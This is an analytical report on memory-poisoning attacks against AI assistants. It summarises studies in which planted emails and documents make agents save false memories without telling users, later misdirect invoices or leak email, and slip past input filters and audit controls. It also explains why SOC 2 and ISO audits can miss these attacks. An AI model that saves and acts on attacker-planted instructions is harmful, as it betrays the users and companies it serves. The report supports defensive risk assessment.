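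Unit 42 left Bedrock Guardrails switched off. This optional Amazon filter includes a policy against prompt attacks. Amazon replied that the problem is easy to mitigate with the platform's existing features, and Unit 42 agrees that the platform itself has no vulnerability. Unit 42 says the attack would be stopped by Guardrails and a pre-processing prompt, which has a model check the user's input, but it reports no test with either in place. The pre-processing prompt would have little to examine because the user's input was only a link, so stopping the attack would probably depend mainly on Guardrails. No customer was involved, and Unit 42 mentions no change to the service. The demonstration shows that a developer who keeps the default summary settings and leaves the filter off can end up with an agent vulnerable to this attack.

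*When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (July 2026) presented MemGhost, a model trained to write emails that plant false memories in personal agents. An attack counted as successful only if it worked end to end and the agent gave the user no sign that it had saved the memory. When the agent was checking email in the background, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% of 56 cases on OpenClaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and in 71.4% on an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code software and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When a user asked for the email check, the figures were 75.0% and 48.2%. Five kinds of hand-written attack email never succeeded against either model, so an attacker would have needed considerable skill or a tool like MemGhost.

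The tests used real agent software and a working mail server, and the attacker had only one try, but other conditions favoured the attack. The researchers put each email directly in the inbox, so no spam filter or company mail gateway could stop it. They also assumed the attacker knew an agent would read the email and could practise on a similar agent beforehand. The new session did not follow weeks of ordinary use, during which an agent might revise or drop the entry. All the users were invented. The researchers promised to inform the developers of the affected software but report no changes by them.

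In one variation, the researchers added a sentence to the user's request asking the agent to state what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, full success fell from 75.0% to 1.8%. The agent still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, compared with 94.6% without the added sentence, and the memory affected the later session in 48.2%. Most of the improvement came from the agent's reply, which gave the user a reason to look at the memory and delete the entry, so a user who ignored the reply would have benefited much less.

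### What the lack of confirmed losses can show

A news search for October to December 2026 found no confirmed loss from memory poisoning. In November, *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still introduced the technique to IT managers as something researchers were warning about. The search could easily have missed a case in a court filing or a regulator's report, but it would probably have found a large, well-publicised loss.

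The lack of cases is fair evidence against frequent attacks that cause large, obvious losses. It is much weaker evidence against quiet ones. Suppose that each successful attack has a probability d that someone notices it, traces it to a planted entry and makes it public. After n independent attacks, the probability of no public case is:

P(no public case) = (1 − d)^n

If d, the chance that a successful attack becomes public, is 1%, there is a 61% chance of no public case after 50 successful attacks, and it takes about 300 for that chance to fall to 5%. If d is 10%, it falls below 5% after about 30. These values are illustrative because nobody has measured d, but the known cases give several reasons to think it is low.

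Users have little to notice because the task they asked for usually succeeds, as the booking did in Unit 42's scenario, and the agent may not mention that it wrote to memory. In the MemGhost tests that began with a user's request, replies gave no sign of the attack in 21.4% of cases with MiniMax-M2.5, which often described its steps at length, and in 82.1% with GPT-5.4, which gave shorter replies. Agents that describe less of what they do are more pleasant to use, but they give users fewer chances to catch a bad write.

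These attacks are also hard to trace. If an assistant sends a payment to the wrong account, the finance department will probably record an error or a fraud and may not have reason to check the assistant's memory. By then, someone may have deleted the email that planted the malicious memory. Even a well-documented finding may not end up in security records, as when OpenAI treated Rehberger's first report as a model safety issue.

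Incident databases can also overstate what happened. The OECD's AI incident monitor, which collects incidents from the news, lists Rehberger's work on Gemini under the headline *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025). The summary beneath it, labelled "AI generated", correctly describes a demonstration by researchers. A risk team that relied on headlines to count incidents would wrongly record the demonstration as a criminal attack.

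The attacks that companies reported to the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in autumn 2026 were more familiar. The agency saw a marked rise in attacks by people using AI, which *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes as fast and cheap. But the agency stated that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", as quoted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). These attackers used AI to break into systems, which differs from poisoning the memory of a company's own assistant. The agency was concerned that AI leaves less margin for error to organisations that neglect basic security, so it would be a mistake to fund work on AI memory by cutting basic security.

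## How often do these attacks succeed, and how should published rates be read?

In one set of tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, documents containing attack text led GPT-5.5 to save a false memory 99.8% of the time. That rate covers only the saving step, for one model and one memory design, with attack text that the researchers had refined through an automated search. When the false memory also had to be retrieved and used, success rates in their tests ranged from 0% to 80%, depending mainly on the model and on whether the later task concerned the same subject as the memory. Estimating a company's risk also requires the number of attempted attacks it can expect, which no study has measured.

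### Rates at each stage

Pulipaka and colleagues built 700 test pairs, each joining an ordinary document, such as a news article, a legal filing or an email, to a false memory that an attacker might want to plant. In 500 pairs, the false memory is meant to change what the assistant says (a behaviour goal), for example by inventing a brand preference. In the other 200, it is meant to change what an agent does (an agent-action goal), for example where it sends files. The researchers ran the pairs on six models, once with the model writing its own memories and once with a separate manager writing them.

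They tested the later stages with 400 of the false memories, in new sessions without the original document. Half of the new tasks were related to the subject of the false memory. Each test began with the false memory already in the store, so that even models that rarely save one would yield enough cases to compare. The table gives the results for agent-action goals, and its last three columns cover only the related tasks.

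| Model | Written, model writes its own memory | Written, separate manager | Retrieved | Used once retrieved | End to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% | 65.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% | 60.0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% | 66.0% |
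| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% | Not reported |

The end-to-end figures apply when the model writes its own memory and a manager retrieves it. They come from a subset of 100 goals with slightly different write rates, so multiplying the other columns does not give exactly the same figures.

The separate manager lowers the write rate for every model because it receives only the user's question and the model's answer, not the document. A false memory can therefore be saved only if the answer repeats it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely saves false memories about agent actions, but it acts on 60% of those it retrieves for related tasks. Its resistance is mostly at the write stage and would help much less if a false memory reached the store by another route, such as a malicious installer.

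Behaviour goals are easier to plant than agent actions. When the model writes its own memory, write rates range from 64.2% on Sonnet to 99.8% on GPT-5.5. End-to-end success on related tasks is 41.0–73.9% for behaviour goals and 3.0–66.0% for agent actions. On unrelated tasks, it is at most 1% for behaviour goals and 5% for agent actions.

The 5% ceiling holds only when a manager selects which memories to retrieve. If the software loads every memory into the context window, attacks succeed up to 11% of the time on unrelated agent tasks and up to 80% on related behaviour goals. For software that fetches the memories closest in meaning to the request, Pulipaka and colleagues estimate a success rate of up to 27.5% on unrelated agent tasks. This estimate is weak because it relies on the manager tests, where Gemini acted on five of only 12 retrieved entries, all of which the manager had chosen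 because they looked relevant. When every memory was loaded, Gemini acted on 10.6% of the false ones in unrelated tasks. Using that rate instead gives an end-to-end success rate of 7%, which is probably a better guess.

### One product worked through

Consider a company whose agent runs on GPT-5.5 with a separate memory manager, and an attacker who wants to change what the agent does. For a later task on the same subject as the planted entry, the chance that one attempt succeeds is the product of the write, retrieval and use rates:

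0.465 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 0.35

For a single unrelated task, the retrieval and use rates both fall to 13%:

0.465 × 0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 0.008

The same product has a success rate of about 35% or under 1%, depending on what the user asks next. The published end-to-end rate for GPT-5.5 is higher, at 65.0%, because it is based on the assumption that the model writes its own memory. A buyer who used the published rate without checking the product's memory design would nearly double the 35% estimate.

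The write rate also depends on which model manages the memory. The 46.5% rate comes from tests that used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, as the manager. Pulipaka and colleagues also compared five managers on 70 documents. With GPT-5.5 answering the user, 52.9% of the false memories reached the store when Flash-Lite was the manager, compared with 11.4% when Claude Haiku 4.5 was. If the rate for agent-action goals fell by the same proportion, the 35% would become about 8%. A company may well know which model answers its staff but not which one its supplier uses to manage memory.

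### Successes on live assistants

Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on each of four public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 cases, Kimi in 22 and Gemini in 16. The researchers had chosen attacks that already worked on the same model in the laboratory, so these rates don't measure how often attacks in general succeed against the real products. They wanted to know whether their reconstruction of each product was faithful, and expected a result close to 100% if it was.

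The Claude results show how much this selection matters. In the laboratory, Sonnet 4.6 saved 6.5% of the 200 false memories about agent actions. The researchers retried six of the successful attacks on the live site, and all six worked again. Even if every laboratory success also worked on the live site, an attack picked at random from the 200 would have only a 6.5% chance of saving a false memory. The live test checked only whether the false memories were saved, not whether they were later retrieved or used.

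The Gemini result may understate or overstate the problem. In several runs, Gemini replied that it could not form memories, although the memory feature was on. In others, it reported saving a memory, but none appeared in the user's list.

### What each percentage is a share of

Researchers define "attack success rate" differently. Dash and colleagues use it for the share of attempts that produce a write to memory. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the share of rules already in memory that later change a decision. Its figures of 59.38–76.39% across four combinations of agent and model therefore exclude attempts that failed at the write stage. Its test also makes a write more likely than in ordinary work, because the first session's task asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and the agent gets a second chance if it does not save the rule at first.

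The success rate for a later stage of an attack can be higher than the rate for an earlier stage if it excludes attempts that had already failed. *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (Huang, Zhang and Jia, 2026) reports a 66.9% write rate for Claude Code and an 81.7% success rate in the later session. The 81.7% must exclude failed writes, since only 66.9% of attempts left anything in memory. Multiplying the two rates gives an end-to-end rate of about 55%. For OpenClaw, 73.7% and 55.5% give about 41%. These rates cover only later tasks that matched the planted rule. The Claude Code results are not evidence about Claude, because the study ran Anthropic's software with DeepSeek and Qwen models.

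The rate also depends on how strictly researchers define success. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) covers attacks in which one skill leaves a file that another skill uses in a later session. Of 1,890 runs, 64.7% ended in some security violation, but only 50.2% followed the whole chain from the earlier session to the later one. The larger figure includes violations that did not need the whole chain.

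Some high success rates come from very few trials. Ma and colleagues ran each attack setting 15 times on Claude Sonnet 4.6, with success rates between 53% and 100%. At the 95% confidence level, 15 successes out of 15 are compatible with a true rate as low as about 80%, and 8 out of 15 (53%) with a true rate anywhere from 30% to 75%.

Those results also show that success rates carry over poorly from one study to another. In the tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, Sonnet 4.6 had an end-to-end rate of 3.0% for agent actions, but the MemGhost emails described earlier succeeded about half the time or more against an agent running the same model. The surrounding software, the attack text and the attacker's goal all differed, so a vendor that cites the 3% figure as a property of the model is overstating what the tests showed.

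### Influence over a long series of tasks

A test with only one later task cannot show what happens when an employee keeps using an assistant for weeks. To study this, *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) uses 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks that an agent carries out in order. Each task has its own session, but all the tasks in a trajectory share one memory. The tasks involve office work, travel, banking and Slack. The attacker acts only once, by adding text to something the agent reads, usually in the first session. Typical goals are to make the agent transfer $10 to a certain account or recommend a certain hotel.

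Yang and colleagues compared five open-source memory systems: A-MEM (linked notes), Graphiti (a network of facts), Letta (several tiers of memory), Mem0 (a list of extracted facts), and Memora (facts linked to records of past sessions). In 31 of the trajectories, the agent's memory already held about 50 earlier conversations when the attack text arrived. The researchers also ran these trajectories without that history, which shows the effect of a fuller memory. Each arrow in the table leads from the result without the history to the result with it. All runs used GPT-5.6-Luna.

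| Memory system | Stored | Retrieved, share of later tasks | Influenced, share of later tasks | Trajectories influenced at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 96.77% → 97.58% | 69.99% → 37.98% | 8.24% → 4.66% | 46.77% → 31.45% |
| Graphiti | 96.77% → 100.00% | 13.17% → 5.32% | 2.73% → 1.54% | 25.00% → 12.90% |
| Letta | 96.77% → 95.97% | 55.66% → 7.94% | 14.29% → 0.00% | 37.90% → 0.00% |
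| Mem0 | 49.19% → 47.58% | 38.02% → 19.38% | 6.43% → 2.58% | 32.26% → 21.77% |
| Memora | 97.58% → 96.77% | 74.42% → 44.18% | 8.44% → 5.32% | 60.48% → 45.16% |

How often Graphiti, Letta and Mem0 store attack text is a poor guide to how often it influences later tasks, and a security team that ranked them by write rate would get the order badly wrong. With the history in place, Graphiti stored at least part of the attack text every time, yet the text influenced only 1.54% of later tasks. Letta stored it in 95.97% of trajectories and never acted on it afterwards. Mem0 stored it about half as often as Letta, but the text influenced a later task in more than a fifth of Mem0's trajectories.

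The conversation history had little effect on storage. It lowered influence mainly by making the planted entry compete with more entries at retrieval. For A-MEM and Memora, retrieval fell by at least 30 percentage points, while the share of retrievals that led to the attacker's action stayed at around 12%. Letta, however, stopped acting on the planted entry even when it retrieved it. Yang and colleagues suggest that the earlier conversations affected what Letta promoted to its core memory, which it always shows to the model.

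### How small rates add up

The last two columns of the table differ widely. With the history in place, the attack influenced 5.32% of later tasks on Memora, about one in 19, but it influenced at least one task in 45.16% of trajectories. If every later task has the same chance p of showing the influence, whatever happened in the other tasks, then the chance of at least one success in n tasks is:

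1 − (1 − p)^n

The trajectories had 21 later tasks on average. With p = 0.0532 and n = 21, the formula gives 68%, well above the observed 45%.

Part of the gap comes from using the average length. The trajectories had between 4 and 59 later tasks. An attack has few chances to succeed in a short trajectory, and the extra chances in a very long one add little because success is already likely. Applying the formula to each trajectory's length and averaging the results gives 59%.

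The remaining 14 percentage points mean that successes cluster. Yang and colleagues ran each of the 31 trajectories with four different attacker goals, for 124 runs. Their percentages correspond to 138 influenced tasks out of 2,596, all in 56 runs. Affected runs averaged about 2.5 influenced tasks, and more than half of the runs had none. Tasks in the same run share one write, one stored version of the text and one attacker goal, so several later tasks may go wrong if the memory system keeps a usable version, but none will if it loses the important part.

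An earlier test of Letta shows much stronger clustering. The researchers used attack text they had not optimised and drew all tasks from one kind of work. The attack influenced 15.30% of later tasks and 16.67% of runs, or about seven tasks in each affected run, when the average run had fewer than eight later tasks. If the attack had influenced each task independently, it would have affected about 65% of runs. For a company, clustering means that a given number of bad actions harms fewer users, but harms those users repeatedly.

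The shared write also limits how the 35% from the GPT-5.5 example can grow. Putting 0.35 into the formula for two related tasks gives 58%, which is impossible, because the agent saves the false memory in only 46.5% of attempts. The write happens once, so only the later stages repeat. If w is the write rate and s is the chance that a later task both retrieves and uses the entry, the chance of at least one success is:

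w × (1 − (1 − s)^n)

For related tasks, s is about 0.76, so two tasks bring the total to 44% and further ones bring it closer to 46.5%. For unrelated tasks, s is only about 0.017, but 100 of them would bring the total to 38%. The 38% figure is probably too high, since the formula still treats later tasks as independent once the entry is in the store. Even so, the risk from unrelated tasks can become substantial if nobody removes the entry, although the rate for a single one is under 1%.

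### What moves the rates

Whether the later task is related to the attack has the most consistent effect on success rates. Across the six models that Pulipaka and colleagues tested, agents acted on a false memory in 78.8% of related tasks and 12.2% of unrelated ones. In the MemoryDojo runs without the long history, attack text aimed at one kind of work influenced 24.04% of later tasks of that kind on Memora and 3.24% of other tasks. An attack aimed at a narrow job, such as processing invoices, therefore succeeds more often against an agent that does only that job than against a general assistant, because nearly all of that agent's tasks are related to the attack.

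Attacks can succeed far less often when the agent's memory already contains harmless entries. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) retested an attack on a health-records agent whose memory all staff share. The attack makes the agent look up the wrong patient, and its inventors had reported write rates above 95%. With an empty memory, it succeeded in 62% of attempts with GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% with Llama-3.1-8B. With six harmless memories in the store, success fell to 6.67% and 0%. Both models are small and old, and the experiment used a single pair of patients, so the exact numbers deserve little weight.

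A well-used memory can still be vulnerable. Harmless memories seem to protect the user mainly when they are about the same subject as the planted entry. Two of the six harmless memories concerned the same patient as the planted ones, so they competed with them directly. Pulipaka and colleagues placed false memories in stores of 40–60 entries, and a search by meaning still returned them for at least 90% of related requests. Huang and colleagues also found no steady decline in attack success after up to five harmless interactions. On Claude Code, the success rate fell from 86.7% to 50.0% for an attack triggered by a form, but only from 96.7% to 93.3% for one triggered by a calendar entry.

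Attack success depends on the combination of model and memory system, so neither can be ranked on its own. In MemoryDojo's tests within one kind of work, attacks on Letta influenced 46.26% of later tasks with GPT-5.6-Luna and 4.94% with GPT-5.4-mini. With Memora, GPT-5.4-mini had the higher rate, at 48.66% compared with 29.76% for GPT-5.6-Luna. Models appear to differ more in what they save than in what they do with a bad entry. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten undefended agents and found that poisoned memory changed between 54.67% and 66.87% of answers, a fairly narrow range. Entries that arrived through tool outputs or other agents did more damage than those from user input.

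Success rates also depend on the attacker's skill. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, a simpler attack from earlier work planted behaviour goals in GPT-5.5 only 4.2% of the time, compared with 99.8% for the optimised text. The simpler attack still reached 79.0% on DeepSeek V4 Pro, so even an unsophisticated attacker can often succeed against some models. When Yang and colleagues optimised their attack text for each memory system, its influence on later tasks roughly doubled on A-MEM and tripled on Letta, but barely changed on Graphiti.

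### What no study measures

All of these rates are measured after the attack text has reached the agent, so they exclude the chance that an attacker targets the company, the text gets past its mail filters and someone gives it to an assistant. Pulipaka and colleagues note that they did not systematically test whether users review, correct or delete false memories. No study reports how often real employees later return to the subject of a planted entry, although this could change the result by a factor of more than 40 in the GPT-5.5 example.

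*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to counting attempts. The researchers searched about 1.2 billion web addresses collected in October 2025 for instructions aimed at AI systems. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million. Site operators had placed about 80% of these instructions, and many were meant to protect content or identify bots. When the researchers tested such instructions on 13 models, compliance never exceeded 8%.

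Khodayari and colleagues counted pages containing any instruction to an AI system and did not check whether it was meant to change a stored memory, so their figure of eight pages per million is not the rate of memory poisoning. Their search relied on known phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions, so it would have missed a false statement written as an ordinary fact. It also did not cover email, shared documents or software packages, which an attacker could aim at a particular company.

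A risk team has to make its own assumption about how many attempts will reach the agent, and the expected number of successes depends heavily on it. At a success rate of 35%, one attempt a year would lead to about one success every three years, while one attempt a month would lead to about four successes a year.

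## Why do conventional audit checklists miss these attacks?

A company can pass a properly conducted security audit while its AI assistant's memory contains a planted entry. Most of the controls that auditors check cover computers, accounts, code and databases, and an assistant's memory can fall outside all of them.

Suppose the accounts assistant from the earlier example saves the false invoice address in March, the yearly audit takes place, and the assistant first uses the address in April. The table lists seven controls the company might have, in typical wording, and how the saved address gets past each one.

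| Cause | Typical checklist line | Evidence an auditor accepts | How a planted entry survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests run in one session and reset between cases | Testers attack the system every year and staff fix what they find | The testers' report and closed repair tickets | The test ends before any later session can use the entry |
| Asset lists leave out memory stores | The company keeps an inventory of hardware, software and databases | The inventory and a data-flow diagram | Nobody owns or reviews a store that is not on the list |
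| Change control tracks only code and model versions | A second person approves every change | A sample of change tickets with approvals | The entry changes the agent's behaviour without creating a ticket |
| Input filters check only the user's messages | A filter screens input to the AI system | The filter's settings and test results | The text arrives in a retrieved document or from the store |
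| Access reviews check only permissions | Managers review access rights every quarter | Signed reviews of accounts and roles | The agent has permission to do the harmful thing |
| Logs expire too soon | The company keeps security logs for a set period | Retention settings and sample logs | The record of the write is gone when someone looks for it |
| Incident plans stop at the session | Staff contain and close incidents under a written plan | The plan, a practice exercise and closed incidents | Staff end the session and leave the entry in the store |

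### Tests that stop at the end of a session

In a penetration test, hired testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. EY's *AI vulnerability discovery is reshaping SOC reporting* gives "annual penetration testing is performed with findings remediated" as an example of wording that may no longer satisfy an auditor. The accounting firm is concerned that AI speeds up attacks on ordinary software. For an assistant with memory, the wording has another gap, because it leaves open whether the test covers more than one session.

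A tester would typically give the assistant an email with hidden instructions, look for a wrong answer or action, and reset the assistant before the next case. Resetting is good practice because leftovers from one case could distort the next. But the accounts assistant summarises the email correctly, so the tester records a pass, and the reset deletes the false address from memory. On the live system, the address stays because nobody resets the memory. The tester would catch the problem only by reading the memory or asking for the invoices in a new session before the reset.

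Researchers long tested agents in the same way. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, two test suites from 2024, measure whether hidden text in a tool's output can take over an agent. According to Dash and colleagues, both score the result in the same session the text appears in. A third suite, Agent Security Bench, includes a memory-poisoning attack, but to Leong's knowledge (*Injection-Execution Dissociation*, 2026), none of the three scores the write, the stored content and the later action separately across sessions.

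These suites do what their designers intended, but a vendor's good score on one of them is not evidence about memory. Tests of memory quality do not cover attacks on memory either. Dash and colleagues point out that LoCoMo, LongMemEval and MemBench measure how faithfully a system remembers, with no attacker involved. A system that recalled a planted entry perfectly would do well on such a test.

Even a test with several sessions can produce a false pass. Leong gave agents a memory, a document search and simulated email. In the first session, the user asked the agent to find compliance rules in the company's documents and save them. One of the rules falsely required copies of outgoing email to go to an outside address. Two unrelated sessions followed. In the fourth session, the user asked the agent to review its stored policies and draft a status email.

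An early screen of 21 commercial models found nothing because the malicious document was not in the collection the agents searched. Once the document was included, 18 of 29 model versions sent email to the attacker in at least some runs. An auditor who saw only the early results would have had a clean report, even though the test covered memory over four sessions.

The wording of the final request mattered too. When the user asked for a draft, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each, but they also sent almost no email. When the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, GPT-5.4 leaked in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in 5 of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 6 of 20. Leong calls this follow-up exploratory, and the set-up favoured the attacker, since two of the three documents in the collection were malicious. The rates therefore don't carry over to real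 offices, but the difference shows that a test can make a vulnerable agent look safe if it never invites the harmful action.

### Stores that no list includes

Auditors use an asset inventory to identify what a company needs to protect. According to Wolf & Company's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports*, current guidance for SOC 2 audits emphasises a comprehensive inventory of hardware and accurate diagrams of networks and data flows. A company can produce all of these without mentioning its AI assistant's memory. The memory may be a text file on a developer's laptop, in which case the inventory lists only the laptop, or a feature of a rented product, in which case it lists only the supplier.

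The omission also affects other controls, because staff often use the inventory to decide what else to check. A store missing from the inventory is likely to have no owner or log and to be left out of the next penetration test. The company can still give the auditor an access review for every listed system, even if no one has reviewed access to the missing store.

Change control has a similar gap. It is meant to stop anyone from changing how a system behaves without a second person's approval. Wolf & Company says the guidance treats this separation as critical, so that nobody approves or tests their own work. An agent that saves its own memories breaks this principle whenever it saves one, because it decides what to save, writes the text and puts it into use without a ticket recording the change.

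In conventional software, tracking code and settings catches most changes in behaviour. With an agent, stored text can change behaviour while the code and the model stay the same, as the harmless convention did in Ma and colleagues' tests. If a developer had added that convention to the program, the company would have required a review. An auditor who samples change tickets cannot find the stored version because it has no ticket.

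### Filters that the text never passes

Many companies put a filter in front of their AI system to catch malicious instructions, often between the user and the model, where it checks only the messages the user types. It doesn't check the email about invoices, which reaches the model through the mail tool, or the saved address, which reaches the model from the store two weeks later.

One of the two filters Leong tested in this position was a classifier. Leong built it from 48 short examples and tested it on 12 others, all of which it classified correctly. Half of the 60 examples were attacks. An auditor who asked for proof that the filter works would have received a perfect score. But during the attack, the filter never examined the malicious document, because the document came from the search tool.

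A filter's position is only part of the problem. The small filters that Leong placed at the search step received the document but did not flag it. Position can also favour the defender. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found put their instructions into the user's own message, where a filter on user input would at least receive them. A company should therefore check, for each write channel, whether the text passes through a filter on its way into or out of the store, because a checklist item about "input to the AI system" does not establish this.

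### An authorised agent doing an authorised thing

Access reviews check who can do what. Companies that use agents probably already have some controls of this kind, according to *Addressing Control Gaps in Agentic AI Governance* (Kale, 2026), an article in the journal of ISACA, an association for IT auditors. The article mentions human approval before high-impact actions, logs of what agents do, and role-based access, which gives each account only the permissions its role needs.

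Permission controls limit the damage, since an agent that cannot send email cannot send invoices to the wrong address. But the accounts agent has to send invoices, so a reviewer will correctly conclude that it needs that permission. Its permissions do not change when it saves a false address. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an outsider gets a program to use authority that the outsider lacks.

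Human approval can catch the attack only if the approver has something to check the request against. A supervisor who sees a request to send the month's invoices to a plausible address will probably approve it. If the request also showed that the address came from a memory saved while the assistant was reading a supplier's email, the supervisor would have a reason to check. Auditors normally ask for evidence that someone approved each action, and that evidence would exist even if the supervisor never saw where the address came from.

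### Logs and incident plans that end too early

To find out how the false address entered the store, an investigator needs the record of the session that saved it. That record has to survive the entry's dormancy and also the time people take to notice the harm and start looking:

log retention ≥ dormancy + time from first harmful use to investigation

Suppose the entry has no effect for 14 days, a customer asks about a missing invoice 60 days after the assistant first misdirects it, and the company takes another 30 days to suspect the assistant. The investigation then begins 104 days after the entry was written. If the company keeps detailed logs for 90 days, it deleted the record of the write on day 90, two weeks before the investigation began. The auditor would have found a 90-day rule and settings that enforced it, which is all the control required.

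Amazon's Bedrock Agents can keep session summaries for up to 365 days, so if logs are kept for only 90 days, a planted entry could remain for 275 days after the record of its origin is deleted. Keeping logs longer helps only if they include the text written to memory and its source. A transcript may leave out a memory manager's writes, and a log might record only "memory updated".

Incident plans have a related weakness. Ending the session, deleting the email and changing any leaked passwords is a reasonable response to an ordinary prompt injection, but it does not remove an entry that the attack saved. Staff can still close the incident after taking these steps, and an auditor who samples closed incidents will find that they followed the plan.

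Emptying an agent's memory may not stop the attack. When Leong removed the tool that agents use to recall memories, most models stopped leaking. But three models, from Mistral, Z.AI and OpenAI, still leaked in 32.5% to 97.5% of runs, because they again found the original document in the company's collection and rebuilt the instruction from it. A plan that treats the memory and the document collection as separate systems with separate owners could leave one of the two copies in place.

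### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 attest

Customers mostly learn about these controls through a SOC 2 report or an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and both depend heavily on what the supplier chose to include.

The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria for SOC 2 audits. Its *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023) provides criteria for evaluating controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy in all or part of an organisation. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the supplier decides whether to add the others. One of these optional categories, processing integrity, concerns whether a system's work is complete and accurate, and is the closest match for an assistant that sends invoices to the wrong place.

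The 2022 revision changed only the points of focus, not the criteria, as Colby (2023) explains in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*. The points of focus are guidance on what a company might consider in meeting each criterion. According to Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus*, a company's controls need not address every point, as long as the company and its auditor decide that the controls materially meet the criteria. Two companies with quite different controls can therefore both receive clean reports.

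The supplier also writes the system description that the auditor examines. For example, a published report on Prog Leasing (2026), a lease-to-own company, covers the company's "Lease to Own Services System" from July 1, 2024 to June 30, 2025, and applies 2018 criteria for what a description should contain. Such boundaries are normal and show the reader exactly what the auditor examined. If a supplier's AI assistant falls outside the boundary, or the description mentions the assistant but not its memory, the auditor's opinion gives a customer little information about entries planted in that memory.

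AICPA has proposed changes to its SOC 2 criteria but has not yet adopted them. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the draft adds points of focus on prompt manipulation, data poisoning, model monitoring and other AI topics. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. If AICPA approves the draft, the new criteria will apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027, though companies may adopt them earlier. KPMG's *The future of SOC reporting* also expects criteria written specifically for SOC 2 and for SOC 3, its counterpart for the general public.

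The draft could prompt auditors to ask about memory, but they could still miss it. "Data poisoning" often refers to training data, so a company might describe only its checks on that data, not what the assistant saves. And if points of focus remain optional, an auditor could accept a set of controls that doesn't address this one.

In November 2026, AICPA also asked for comments on a second proposal, new criteria for the system description (O'Bannon, 2026, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*). This proposal may matter more because, if suppliers had to list every persistent store in the description, those stores would come within the audit before anyone argued about controls. AICPA has also joined the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company in offering a certification for AI systems and agents that is separate from SOC 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC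 Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and a certificate attests that an organisation manages security as the standard requires. The organisation sets the scope, assesses the risks within it and chooses controls to treat them. It then records which of the 93 reference controls in the 2022 edition apply, and why, in a Statement of Applicability. The certification auditor checks that the organisation did this properly and follows its own decisions.

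That puts more weight on the risk assessment than a SOC 2 audit does. If the assistant is in scope, a good auditor could object that the assessment ignores information the assistant stores and relies on. But the auditor has to know that the store exists, and an organisation that never thought of memory as an asset is unlikely to mention it. The certificate gives customers no test results. A customer who cares about memory would learn more from the scope statement and the Statement of Applicability, if the supplier will share them.

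The auditor's diligence matters under either scheme. A summary in Journal of Accountancy's *Performing an attest engagement* reports that accountants warn the push for high-volume SOC work may reduce quality and objectivity. An auditor under pressure to finish quickly has little reason to question a system description that looks complete.

### How far existing controls go

A security manager could fairly object that none of this calls for new rules, because companies already have general controls for integrity, changes, logs and input that they could apply to memory. The AICPA criterion on changes, for example, covers changes to data as well as to software. The SOC 2 criteria also have many links to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. Open Security Architecture's *SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* counts 385 pairings of a criterion with a control in AICPA's own mapping, though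 its stricter analysis keeps only 135.

Four controls in the NIST catalogue seem especially relevant. SI-7 requires checks for unauthorised changes to software and information, CM-3 requires review and approval of changes, AU-11 requires the organisation to keep audit records for a set time, and SI-10 requires it to check that input is valid. The organisation decides which information to check, which kinds of change to control, how long to keep records and which inputs to validate, so it can extend these controls to the assistant's memory on its own. If it has not done so, the controls fail because their scope is too narrow.

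Filling in the blanks solves some problems almost completely. Under AU-11, a company can base the log retention period on how long its memory stores keep entries, and make sure the log records the source of each write. This takes storage, and the logs may contain personal information, but the control then works as intended. Adding memory to the asset list and the incident plan is similarly straightforward.

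CM-3 works well for skill files, hooks and shared configuration files, which are few and change slowly enough for someone to read every change. Saved facts are harder to review. If 200 employees' assistants each save five facts a day, a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each needs more than eight hours a day. The reviewer also wouldn't know whether an employee really prefers invoices to go to a particular address. Asking employees to confirm the facts their own assistants save would spread the work, and each employee is the one person who knows whether such a preference is real.

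Whether SI-7 catches a false entry depends on how the entry got into the store. A common integrity check compares a file with an approved copy and flags any difference. It could have caught MemoryTrap, in which an installer rewrote an agent's memory files from outside. The false invoice address came in through the assistant's own memory tool, so the change was authorised. An integrity check would accept the false address and protect it from tampering, just as it protects the true ones.

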